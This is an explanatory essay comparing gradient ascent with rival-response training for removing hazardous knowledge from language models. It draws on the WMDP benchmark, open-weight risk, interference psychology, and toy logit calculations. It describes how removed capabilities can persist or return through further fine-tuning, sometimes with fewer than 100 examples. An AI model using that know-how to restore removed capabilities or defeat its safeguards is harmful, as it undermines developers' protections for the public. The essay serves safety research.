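# Rival responses or suppression: which removes a dangerous capability from an AI model more durably

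## What it means to remove a capability from a model

Capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has a given piece of knowledge or skill. Developers mostly attempt it on knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, such as how to make a virus more contagious or how to break into a power company's network. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, pick up this knowledge because some of the enormous amount of text they train on covers virology, chemistry and hacking. Much of this knowledge also has legitimate uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or help someone design a deadly pathogen.

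Two common methods work by training the model a little more. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the dangerous answer without teaching it a replacement. Rival-response training teaches the model a different answer to the same question, such as a wrong answer or a bland, generic one. Psychologists have studied a human version of this since the 1890s. A person who learns a new response to an old cue often has trouble recalling the old response. Psychologists have long argued over whether the old response is still there, and there is now much the same argument about AI models.

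### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a large network of simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers often call the units neurons, because they loosely resemble the neurons in brains, and call the strength of each connection a weight. A current model has billions of weights. They are numbers that determine what the model writes, and nobody types facts into them. Anyone with a copy of the weights effectively has a copy of the model.

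The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next in existing text. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, 1% gives about 4.6, and 100% gives zero. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch of text. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model writes fluently and can reproduce a great many facts.

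*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of removal methods, describes knowledge in a model as spread over many weights and tangled up with other knowledge, so an edit aimed at one fact can damage unrelated ones. A developer therefore can't just find where a dangerous fact is stored and delete it.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, using a smaller, hand-picked set of examples, on a model that already works. A company might fine-tune a general model on legal documents to make it better at law. Gradient ascent and rival-response training are both forms of fine-tuning, and so is the most obvious way to undo them.

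A developer who removes a capability needs two sets of examples. The forget set holds the content to remove, such as papers on how viruses become more transmissible. The retain set holds material the model must still handle well, such as ordinary biology or everyday prose. Without a retain set, a developer could simply scramble all the weights, which would remove the model's knowledge of virology but also its ability to write a sentence. Shankar and colleagues note that removing the forget set's content more aggressively tends to make the model worse in general, while protecting the retain set tends to leave the removal incomplete.

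Perfect removal would leave a model that matches the never-taught model, the one that the same training procedure would have produced if the forget set had never been in the data. If *A(D)* is the model that a training procedure *A* produces from a body of data *D*, and *F* is the forget set, then the never-taught model is *A(D without F)*. Building one for every removal is too expensive at full scale, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. With small models it is feasible. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text about dangerous biology. The filtered models gave them something close to a real never-taught model for comparison.

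### Why published weights raise the stakes

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals, and the model still has the knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed removal as a remedy for companies that keep their weights private. The company would remove the hazardous knowledge before offering the model to the public, and would keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as security professionals and virologists. Anyone who got past the public version's refusals would then learn little of use from it. Such a company can also filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, close accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model, so removal is one of several safeguards.

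Almost none of that works for an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such a release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. The company also can no longer see who uses the model or for what. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. Users may also be able to turn off filters that run alongside the model.

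The only safeguards left are the changes the developer made to the weights, and the user can change the weights too. O'Brien and colleagues call this the defining challenge of open-weight safety. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

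Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which confines the risk at the frontier mostly to well-resourced groups. But a single such group could make an altered copy and distribute it. Safeguards can also be lost without an attacker. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safeguards, so a firm that adapts an open model to its own paperwork might undo a protection without noticing.

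To count as removed from an open-weight model, a dangerous capability must be absent at release and stay absent after other people train the model on any data they choose. Researchers check this with a retraining test, in which they train the altered model further and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns.

### The usual yardstick

Any such measurement needs a test of hazardous knowledge, preferably one that is safe to publish. Most of the field now uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues built. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. A removal method looks successful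 if it lowers a model's WMDP score towards 25% while leaving its scores on general tests unchanged. The usual general test is MMLU, which covers 57 topics including law, history and the sciences.

Li and colleagues used proxy questions about closely related topics, because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Some questions cover precursors of dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before the design of new ones, so a model that lacks knowledge of the first should also lack much of the second. Other questions cover neighbouring topics, or single components that would be of little use alone. The team left out most defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, because removing it would not make a model safer.

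A high WMDP score is thus weak evidence of danger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have all the facts and still lack the reasoning to combine them into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions test factual knowledge, whereas helping with a real biological weapon might also require a model to interpret images and operate software tools.

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. Leaving aside some quirks of multiple-choice scoring, that inference seems fair for a model that never read the material, but it is much weaker for one that used to score well and was then trained to score badly.

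### Gone, outcompeted or blocked

As a harmless example, suppose a model was trained on several pages about a family named Henderson, whose dog is Biscuit. Given the cue "The name of the Hendersons' dog is", it continues with "Biscuit". A developer tries to remove this fact, then tests whether "Biscuit" is still the model's most likely answer. The invented figures below compare the original model, a model never trained on anything about the family, and three altered models. All three altered models would pass the test, since none gives "Biscuit" as its most likely answer.

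| Model | Probability of "Biscuit" | Probability of "Pepper" | What it takes to get "Biscuit" as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.1% | Nothing |
| Never-taught | 0.5% | 0.5% | Teaching the name |
| Altered: gone | 0.5% | 0.5% | Teaching the name again, from nothing |
| Altered: outcompeted | 3% | 95% | Weakening "Pepper" |
| Altered: blocked | 0.0001% | 0.5% | Lifting the block |

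If the knowledge is gone, the altered model behaves like the never-taught one. It gives some common dog's name, and nothing in its weights connects the Hendersons with Biscuit. No removal method can prevent someone from teaching it the name again, but the teaching takes as many examples as it would with a model whose training data never mentioned the family.

In the outcompeted case, the developer has trained the model to answer "Pepper". The link from the Hendersons to Biscuit may be nearly as strong as it ever was, but the link to Pepper is now stronger. The evidence is that "Biscuit" is the second most likely answer and still six times as likely as in the never-taught model, which a test that looks only at the top answer would miss. The model could answer "Biscuit" again if asked a question that the Pepper training didn't cover, or after a little further training that weakens the new link.

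When knowledge is blocked, no rival answer takes its place. The model might produce gibberish, say that it doesn't know, or name a dog at random. The early parts of the network still produce "Biscuit", but something nearer the output lowers its probability. Nothing in a model that was never taught the name would make one ordinary dog's name thousands of times less likely than the others, so a probability that low suggests that the model still contains the fact.

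Real models may not fit neatly into one of these cases. For example, an old association could lose half its strength and also compete with a rival response. The old trace is whatever remains of the original association after removal, however much or little.

Shankar and colleagues instead sort the outcomes by depth. The shallowest is behavioural suppression, where the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary questions. Next is a weakening of the model's internal representations. The deepest is true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set. True forgetting is "gone" in the dog example, but behavioural suppression covers both the outcompeted and the blocked model, which look alike from the outside. That category is too coarse for comparing the two training methods. Teaching "Pepper" ought to produce competition, pushing down "Biscuit"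 ought to produce something more like a block, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be equally easy to undo. The word suppression is more useful if kept for the narrower case, in which training makes the old response less likely without replacing it or removing what the weights hold.

### The question and three answers to it

The question is whether a dangerous capability stays removed longer when a developer trains a rival response or only suppresses the old one, given that someone may train the model again later.

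One view is that a rival response lasts longer than suppression, because the model has learned to give a new answer to the same cue, and anyone who wants the old answer back has to displace the new one first. A second view is that both methods only hide the old knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, concluded this about most of the removal methods they tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. A third view is that only knowledge a model never learned stays absent, which is why O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data instead of trying to remove knowledge from a finished model.

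"Unlearning" means different things in machine learning and psychology. In machine learning, it is the usual name for any kind of capability removal. The term caught on when researchers wanted to erase particular people's data from trained models for privacy reasons, and it stayed in use when the target became hazardous knowledge. Because the word describes a method's purpose, researchers apply it even to methods that may leave all the old knowledge in the weights. Psychologists use it to mean that an old association loses strength while a person learns a new one, and their experiments test, among other things, whether this happens at all. A psychologist could examine the model that answers "Pepper", find the link to Biscuit at full strength, and report that no unlearning had taken place, although a machine-learning paper would list the procedure as an unlearning method. "Capability removal"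 is a clearer name for what developers attempt, and "associative weakening" will do for what psychologists mean.

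## What a century of experiments found about interference and forgetting

To study how a new answer affects an old one, psychologists usually teach people both and then ask for one. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) describes the standard design, in which people study a list of word pairs such as "house–rent", then a second list that pairs the same cues with new words, such as "house–lease". Later the experimenter shows them "house" and asks for its partner from one of the lists. Psychologists write the cue as A, the old answer as B and the new answer as C, so people learn A-B and then A-C.

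A control group also learns two lists, but its lists share no cues. Both groups are equally tired and have waited equally long, so any difference in recall should come from the shared cue. People who learned "house–rent" and then "house–lease" typically recall "rent" less often than the control group does, which is retroactive interference. They also recall "lease" less often than people who had no earlier partner for "house", which is proactive interference.

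Rival-response training has the same structure. The question about a virus is A, the dangerous answer is B, and the harmless answer the developer trains afterwards is C.

### Competing answers

*Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, dates the first experiments to 1893 and 1894, when John Bergström timed people sorting cards. They sorted a deck of 80 cards, each showing one of ten simple words or pictures, into piles, then sorted the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often fell back on the old arrangement. People whose second deck had different words or pictures sorted it about as fast as the first, so tiredness didn't cause the delay. Interference shrank as Bergström lengthened the gap between the sorts from 3 seconds to 8 minutes. He attributed the delay to "the interference of still persisting associations"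 and rejected the idea that the new arrangement had wiped out the old one. That seems right for his card sorters, but they had barely practised the new arrangement, so his experiments don't settle what happens after long practice.

In 1900 Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker showed that later learning can impair memory of earlier learning. Volunteers studied pairs of nonsense syllables. Some then studied another list or, in some experiments, described three landscape paintings. They remembered the original pairs worse than volunteers who had nothing to do in between. Müller and Pilzecker thought that a new memory needs time to settle and that any demanding activity can disrupt it before then. According to the encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting*, most psychologists abandoned this explanation because new learning still interferes long after the old memory should have settled, and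 because similarity to the old material matters much more than how demanding the new task is.

Another popular idea was that memories fade if people don't use them. Against this, John McGeoch argued in 1932 that time itself can't cause forgetting. He drew on a 1924 study by Jenkins and Dallenbach, in which two students forgot far less of a list after sleeping than after the same time awake.

McGeoch's own explanation was response competition. Several answers become attached to one cue, and the person gives whichever is strongest at the moment of recall. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) explains that, on this account, learning A-C does not weaken the old association, A-B. If C is stronger, the person says C. If B and C are about equally strong, they may block each other, so that the person says nothing. In the dog example,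 "Biscuit" would keep its full strength even when the person says "Pepper".

In 1940 Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin tested a consequence of this theory. If new answers crowd out old ones, people should often give a new answer by mistake, and these intrusions should become more common as interference grows. Melton and Irwin had people learn a list, practise a second list for varying numbers of trials, and then relearn the first. With more practice on the second list, interference grew and then levelled off, while intrusions rose and then fell steeply. After the most practice, people failed to recall many old answers without giving new ones in their place.

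Melton and Irwin concluded that competition alone could not explain the forgetting. They called the other factor "Factor X" and suggested that it was the weakening of old associations. While people practise the new list, old answers keep coming to mind and turning out to be wrong, and on this view each failure weakens the old association a little.

A simpler explanation for the missing intrusions was that people get better at telling the lists apart with practice, so they may think of the new answer, realise it's wrong and keep quiet. According to Delprato, Benton Underwood tested this in 1950 by giving people eight seconds to answer instead of the usual two. If they had been losing time silently rejecting C, the extra seconds should have let some of them find B, but recall didn't improve in that way. This supported associative weakening, although only indirectly.

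### Asking for both answers

*A Model for Interference and Forgetting* (Mensink and Raaijmakers, 1988) describes a 1954 experiment in which George Briggs interrupted people at set points during learning, showed them the cues and asked for the first answer that came to mind. Answers from either list were acceptable, so people had no reason to hold one back. As they practiced the new list, they gave answers from the old one less and less often. But the test couldn't detect whether someone who gave the new answer also remembered the old one.

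In 1959 Jean Barnes and Underwood had people learn eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got all eight right in one run. People then practised new adjectives for the same syllables, with separate groups stopping after 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials. Everyone then saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. Nobody had to choose between the adjectives or work out quickly which list each belonged to. If competition between them were the only cause of forgetting, people should therefore have recalled the old adjectives about equally well after 1 trial and after 20.

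The more trials people had on the new list, the fewer old adjectives they could write down and the more new ones. The time taken by the extra trials could not account for the loss. According to Delprato, psychologists generally regarded this as the first conclusive evidence of associative weakening. A later attempt to reproduce the experiment with an artificial neural network produced a more extreme result. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes that forgetting as catastrophic rather than gradual, so the human results can't simply be applied to machines.

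Barnes and Underwood compared the loss of the old adjectives to extinction in animals, and did not conclude that the adjectives had gone from memory. A rat that has learned to press a bar for food gradually stops pressing if the food stops coming, but it often starts again after a rest, so it can't have forgotten how. An old adjective that keeps coming to mind and being wrong is like the unrewarded bar press. Underwood had preferred this comparison since 1948, because he had seen old answers hold up surprisingly well over time. Bäuml (1996) distinguishes storage loss from retrieval failure, and either could explain why a person can't write down an adjective in four minutes.

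Delprato found that repeated attempts at recall could bring back some of the lost answers. His volunteers learned an eight-pair list almost perfectly, then practised another for 14 trials. Some then spent about seven minutes repeatedly trying to recall the original answers without feedback. On the two-answer test, they recalled more of the old list than people who had spent that time on an unrelated task. The extra attempts made no difference for people who had learned only one list. A simple extinction theory predicts that unrewarded attempts should weaken the old answers further, not restore them. The result is also strong evidence against erasure, because people can't recall answers that have been erased.

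In 1971, Edwin Martin raised another difficulty for associative weakening. If learning "house–lease" is what weakens "house–rent", people who can recall "lease" should be less likely than others to recall "rent". MacLeod reports Martin's finding that recall of the two answers is independent, so whether someone can give the new answer to a particular cue doesn't predict whether they can give the old one. Mensink and Raaijmakers cite further evidence for independence, published in 1978 by James Greeno and colleagues, who took it to contradict associative weakening. Independence does seem hard to reconcile with each new association weakening its own predecessor, though something that affected all the old answers alike could still produce the overall loss. If models behaved in the same way, a developer who had trained "Pepper" to near certainty would not know from that how well the model retained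 "Biscuit".

### Old answers that come back

In *Retroactive and proactive inhibition after five and forty-eight hours* (1948), Underwood had people learn two lists with the same cues, one straight after the other. Five hours later, they recalled more of the new list than the old. By 48 hours, recall of the new list had fallen to the level of the old, which on average had not changed. People normally forget things over two days, so Underwood proposed that the old answers were being forgotten as usual but also recovering from extinction, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

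Recall of the old list didn't rise, so this is evidence of spontaneous recovery only relative to ordinary forgetting. Briggs found an outright increase when he asked for the first answer that came to mind. The two-answer test gave less consistent results. Mensink and Raaijmakers report that R. J. Koppenaal found no recovery with it in 1963. In 1968 Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser taught people three answers to each cue in turn. Recall of the original answers was higher after 20 minutes than after 2, but their review of earlier work concluded that recovery appears only in specific circumstances. *Interference and Forgetting* suggests that recall of an old answer may not rise if even older answers to the same cue are also recovering and competing with it.

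In his best-known paper, from 1957, Underwood examined why similar students forgot very different amounts of similar lists. As Wixted (2004) recounts in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, the students learned a list to one perfect recital and came back a day later. In some studies they had forgotten about 20% of the list, and in others nearly 80%. The number of other lists they had already learned in the laboratory explained almost all of the difference, with more earlier lists leading to more forgetting of the latest one. Underwood concluded that proactive interference was a much bigger cause of forgetting than psychologists had thought. Spontaneous recovery could explain this, because the earlier answers would lose strength while the student learned the latest list, recover overnight and then compete with it.

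Both findings predict that a rival response learned late, on top of strong old learning, should look best immediately after training, when it is fresh and the old answer is weakest. Later the rival should fade and the old answer should recover. Both effects should be larger when the old learning is stronger. In a 1949 experiment that Mensink and Raaijmakers describe, Underwood had people learn a first list until they got three of eight answers right, all eight, or all eight followed by five more trials. The better they had learned the first list, the more they forgot of the next one.

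A dangerous capability in a language model fits this description quite well, because the model learns it over very long training and learns the rival response afterwards, in a short bout of fine-tuning. The weights don't change while the model is stored, so waiting alone can't bring the capability back. The nearest equivalents to a delay would be further training on other material or a question in a setting unlike the one where the model learned the rival.

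Laboratory volunteers usually learned their lists in one sitting. When Underwood and Bruce Ekstrand later spread the old learning over four days, proactive interference disappeared. *Interference and Forgetting* explains that episodes are easier to tell apart when they are further apart in time. A model's training data is also spread out, with the virology scattered among everything else, so old knowledge might interfere with a new answer less than its quantity suggests. This would make the new answer easier to recall, but it wouldn't remove the old one, and a person who can tell two answers apart can give either one on request.

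### Suppression, context and inhibition

During the 1960s, several researchers also found proactive interference on the two-answer test. Weakening could not explain this, because people learn the new answers last, so no later learning can weaken them. The theory's only other explanation was competition, which the test was supposed to eliminate. If competition could reduce recall of the new answers on this test, it could also reduce recall of the old ones, so Barnes and Underwood's result was no longer clear evidence of weakening.

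Postman's group explained forgetting by response-set suppression instead of associative weakening. They proposed that people who practise a new list hold back the entire set of old answers, and keep doing so for a while afterwards. As the suppression wears off, old answers return. The theory explains well why people lose some old answers even when the new list has none of the same cues. It also fits an experiment by Postman, Geoffrey Keppel and Stark in which people who had learned adjectives as answers lost fewer of them when the new answers were letters, presumably because they had less need to hold the adjectives back. But MacLeod points out that Postman never specified how the suppression worked, and proactive interference on the two-answer test still needed a separate explanation.

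Another line of work returned to McGeoch's argument that the context in which people learn something becomes part of the cue for recalling it. In 1951 Ina Bilodeau and Harold Schlosberg had people learn two lists, either in the same distinctive room or in two different ones. People who had changed rooms remembered the original list better. Context also includes things that drift on their own, such as a person's mood and thoughts.

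Mensink and Raaijmakers turned this into a mathematical model with no associative weakening in it. When someone sees a cue, they search their memory, and the chance that a search turns up the old answer is

*b s*<sub>B</sub> / (*b s*<sub>B</sub> + *c s*<sub>C</sub> + *other*)

Here *b* and *c* are the strengths of the links from the cue to the old and new answers, *s*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>C</sub> measure how well the present context matches the one in which the person learned each answer, and *other* covers unrelated memories. After finding a memory, the person still has to reconstruct the word from it. For the old answer, the chance of doing so is 1 − *e*<sup>−(*b* + *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>, which depends only on that answer's own strength and context. In the model, a person can search several times before giving up, and Mensink and Raaijmakers usually allowed four searches.

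The figures below are invented and leave out unrelated memories. The old link's strength stays at 1 and its context match at 0.2, so the chance of reconstructing the word is always 70%.

| Moment of the test | Old answer (*b s*<sub>B</sub>) | New answer (*c s*<sub>C</sub>) | Chance that one search finds the old answer | Chance of recalling it within four searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a little practice on the new answer | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 20% | 41% |
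| Just after a lot of practice on the new answer | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 6% | 15% |
| Much later, when the context has changed | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 20% | 41% |

Recall of the old answer falls by more than half and then recovers, although the old link is unchanged. The full model reproduces the general pattern of Barnes and Underwood's results, as well as spontaneous recovery, proactive interference and the independence of the two answers. So a steady fall in recall, even when people are asked for both answers, is not enough to show that old associations have weakened, although they may have.

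Other psychologists think that the mind actively inhibits unwanted memories. Much of their evidence comes from retrieval-induced forgetting, which Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork introduced in 1994. In a typical experiment, people study about 48 category–example pairs, such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana". They then practise recalling half the examples from half the categories, with hints such as "fruit–or". About twenty minutes later, they try to recall everything. They remember "orange" well, but they remember "banana" worse than examples from categories they didn't practise.

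Kliegl and Bäuml give two explanations. Practice may have made "orange" so strong that it now gets in the way of "banana", which is competition again. Or "banana" may have come to mind during practice, and people may have suppressed it to retrieve "orange", leaving "banana" less active in memory. This second explanation, inhibition, resembles the blocked model in the dog example, except that practising a different answer causes the block. A developer who trains a rival response might therefore cause some suppression too. MacLeod, who has argued against inhibition elsewhere, accepts that this research has been very influential but notes that critics don't consider the evidence definitive.

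*Interference and Forgetting* favours inhibition and describes it as useful. Someone who moves from the United States to Britain needs to stop driving on the right, but will want the old habit back on returning. The article holds that inhibited knowledge still exists, unlike overwritten data in a computer, and that people can usually recognise it and relearn it quickly.

### How the theory stands today

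Wixted writes that the classical theory "unraveled". He says the combination of associative weakening and spontaneous recovery is no longer accepted, and cites a 1966 study by Norman Slamecka to show that people don't lose old associations when they learn new ones in the laboratory. He also doubts that proactive interference explains much everyday forgetting. In a 1967 experiment by Ekstrand, people who slept for eight hours after learning two lists with shared cues remembered both better than people who stayed awake. If old answers were the main cause of forgetting new ones, better memory for the old list should have made the new list harder to recall. Wixted thinks mental activity of any kind causes most ordinary forgetting by disrupting memories that haven't yet settled, which is close to what Müller and Pilzecker proposed in 1900.

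MacLeod is much more favourable, and writes that Melton and Irwin's account "continues to capture the essence of interference". He considers competition well established and sees substantial evidence for associative weakening too, perhaps in the form of extinction. He concedes that weakening has a less obvious role in the mathematical models, which rely mainly on competition and changes of context.

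Much of this disagreement is about everyday forgetting. Wixted's main complaint is that people seldom forget things because they have learned a new answer to exactly the same cue. That matters less here, because a developer who trains a rival response is deliberately doing what the list experiments did. On whether learning a new answer weakens the old association, the evidence since 1959 seems to favour Wixted. Competition and context can explain the results that once seemed to require weakening, and the independence of the two answers is difficult to explain if the old association weakens.

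### What makes interference stronger or weaker

Similarity between old and new material had one of the clearest effects on forgetting. In 1920 Edward Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes, then spend three minutes on another task. Recall suffered little when they multiplied numbers, studied consonants or poetry, or read prose. It was considerably worse only when they studied more four-digit numbers. By the same logic, a rival response should interfere most with a dangerous capability when it answers the same question in the same form, and fine-tuning on unrelated text should interfere much less.

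People can sometimes avoid interference between similar things by noticing how those things differ. In 1972 John Gardiner, Fergus Craik and J. Birtwistle gave people three sets of outdoor games to remember, then one set of indoor games. People who didn't notice the change showed the usual proactive interference. Pointing out the change reduced the interference just as much when people came to recall the last set as it did before they studied it. A hint at the test can't have altered what people had stored, so at least part of the difficulty lay in retrieval. Kliegl and Bäuml describe related work on pairs like "house–rent" and "house–lease". People who notice that the second word has changed, and recall the old one while learning the new, may store both together with their order. The interference can then disappear or even become an advantage. A rival response might therefore preserve the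 old answer if learning it brings the old answer to mind.

The amount of practice on each list also mattered. MacLeod cites Slamecka's 1960 finding from prose experiments that interference shrank as people studied the original passage more and grew as they studied the later one more. Interference can also slow recall without making it less accurate. In 1981, John Anderson gave people extra study on material subject to interference until they recalled it as accurately as a control group recalled its own material, but they still took longer to answer.

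Timing had less regular effects. In 1946 Postman and Thelma Alper had people learn a list and then, up to 16 days later, learn another with the same cues. Interference was greatest when people learned the new list either one day after the original or immediately before the test. A developer who tests a model immediately after training a rival response is in the second situation, so the old answer may be close to its least accessible during the test.

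## How gradient ascent and rival-response training change a model

Gradient ascent and rival-response training both repeatedly make small changes to a model's weights until the old answer becomes rare. Their formulas look almost alike, but rival training pushes the old answer down hardest while the model still gives it, whereas ascent pushes hardest once the model has stopped. A model with only three possible answers is enough to show the effect of this difference.

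### The two objectives

Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after question *x*. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which makes *y* more likely. Gradient ascent takes the same loss on the forget set and raises it. Training software normally minimises, so the developer flips the sign and minimises

*L*<sub>ascent</sub> = log *p*(*y* | *x*)

averaged over the forget set, where *y* is the dangerous answer. Rival-response training leaves the sign alone and changes the answer. It minimises

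*L*<sub>rival</sub> = −log *p*(*r* | *x*)

where *r* is the rival answer to the same question. The ascent formula contains no answer except the old one, so the developer has no say in what replaces it. The rival formula doesn't contain the old answer at all, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, call removal targeted if the developer supplies a replacement answer and non-targeted if not.

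Developers rarely use either formula alone. They usually add the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by a weight. Gradient ascent with this added term is called gradient difference.

Gradient ascent is appealing because it looks like training run backwards. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trace it to a 2020 method called NegGrad. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to use it on large language models. They liked it because it needs only examples of bad answers, which are easy to collect, whereas people often have to write the good ones.

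### One cue and three answers

The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If *B*, *C* and *D* are the logits of the only three possible answers, the probability of the first is

*p*<sub>B</sub> = *e*<sup>*B*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*B*</sup> + *e*<sup>*C*</sup> + *e*<sup>*D*</sup>)

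Suppose that B is the old answer, C is the rival, and D is an answer that the developer never trains. Their logits start at 4, 0 and 0, so B has a probability of 96.5% and C and D have 1.8% each. D serves as a baseline, because we would not expect a model that had never learned B to favor B over D.

Now let the developer train in very small steps, changing the logits directly, until B is down to 1%. Calculus gives the change in each logit at each step, as a multiple of the step size:

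| Logit | Rival training on C | Ascent on B |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | −*p*<sub>B</sub> | −(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) |
| *C* | +(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) | +*p*<sub>C</sub> |
| *D* | −*p*<sub>D</sub> | +*p*<sub>D</sub> |

Following these rules gives the results below.

| | Logits of B, C, D | Probabilities of B, C, D | B compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 0, 0 | 96.5%, 1.8%, 1.8% | 55 times as likely |
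| After rival training | 0.04, 4.63, −0.67 | 1%, 98.5%, 0.5% | Twice as likely |
| After ascent | −1.27, 2.63, 2.63 | 1%, 49.5%, 49.5% | A fiftieth as likely |

Rival training has produced a model like the outcompeted one in the dog example, where "Biscuit" was still the second most likely answer, while gradient ascent has produced one like the blocked model, where the old answer is much less likely than an answer nobody taught. A test that measured only how often the model answers B would give both methods the same score.

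The two methods also differ in which stage takes longest. With a step size of 0.001, B stops being the most likely response after about 2,500 steps of rival training, but reducing its probability to 1% takes another 43,000. Ascent takes about 20,500 steps to remove B from the top position and only about 3,000 more to reach 1%. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) pointed out ascent's slow start in *Who's Harry Potter?*, discussing a real model that gave almost 100% probability to "Ron" or "Hermione" as the next word after "Harry Potter's two best friends are". When an answer's probability is that high, each ascent step barely lowers it.

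### Why the old answer stays ahead

Each step of rival training lowers B's logit by the step size times B's current probability. This is nearly the full step size at first but only a hundredth of it once B's probability reaches 1%, so the drop shrinks as B stops appearing. Melton and Irwin likewise thought that an old association weakens only while the old answer still intrudes.

D also loses ground in proportion to its own probability, and this leads to an exact result. Call the step size *η* and the sum of the three exponentials *S*, so that *p*<sub>B</sub> = *e*<sup>*B*</sup>/*S*. When *B* falls by the small amount *η p*<sub>B</sub>, the quantity *e*<sup>−*B*</sup> rises by

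*e*<sup>−*B*</sup> × *η p*<sub>B</sub> = *η*/*S*

The same calculation for D also gives *η*/*S*. Both quantities rise by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes:

*e*<sup>−*B*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*D*</sup> = *e*<sup>−4</sup> − *e*<sup>0</sup> ≈ −0.98

Because this number is negative, *B* stays above *D* however long training goes on. Rearranging it shows that B is always 1 + 0.98*e*<sup>*B*</sup> times as likely as D. This ratio approaches 1 as *B* falls but never reaches it. Lowering B's probability from 1% to 0.1% takes over seven times as many steps as all the training before that, and B is then still 1.4 times as likely as D.

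The same argument applies when there are thousands of possible answers. Rival training on C would leave all the others in their original order, with the old answer, B, at the top, so anyone who could rule out C would get B as the most likely reply.

Gradient ascent has the opposite pattern, lowering *B* at a rate of 1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>. This rate is smallest when the model is certain of B and close to its maximum when the probability of B is near zero. Nothing stops *B* from falling below *D*.

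How far ascent overshoots depends on where the probability goes. Ascent raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability, so a small lead grows. In the example, C and D started level and shared the gains, which left B a fiftieth as likely as D. If C starts with a score of 1 instead of 0, ascent ends with C at 97%, D at 1.6% and B at 1%, so B is about two-thirds as likely as D. With further training B keeps sinking, and at 0.1% it is a fifth as likely as D. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which most of the probability taken from the unwanted answer goes to whichever other answer was already the most likely. The effect is stronger when the unwanted answer is already rare.

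Gradient ascent can create a rival response that the developer didn't choose. Eldan and Russinovich expected that if ascent ever did make "Ron" less likely, the model would switch to "Hermione". In a language model, the next most likely answer is often a paraphrase of the old one. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked the probabilities of different replies during ascent and found that close paraphrases became more likely at first. A model that switched to paraphrasing a dangerous protocol would keep the capability, since the paraphrase is as useful as the original.

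### Why ascent never settles

*L*<sub>rival</sub> has a minimum of zero, reached if the model gives the rival response a probability of 100%. The changes to the model shrink as it approaches that point. A developer can also train towards a full set of target probabilities instead of a single answer. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that the push on each logit then depends on the gap between the current probability and the target, and disappears when the two match.

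*L*<sub>ascent</sub> has no lowest value, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. In the three-answer example, once B is rare, every further 1,000 steps lower its logit by about 1 and raise the other two by about 0.5 each. According to *Stable Forgetting* (2025), a network's weights can also grow without limit under ascent.

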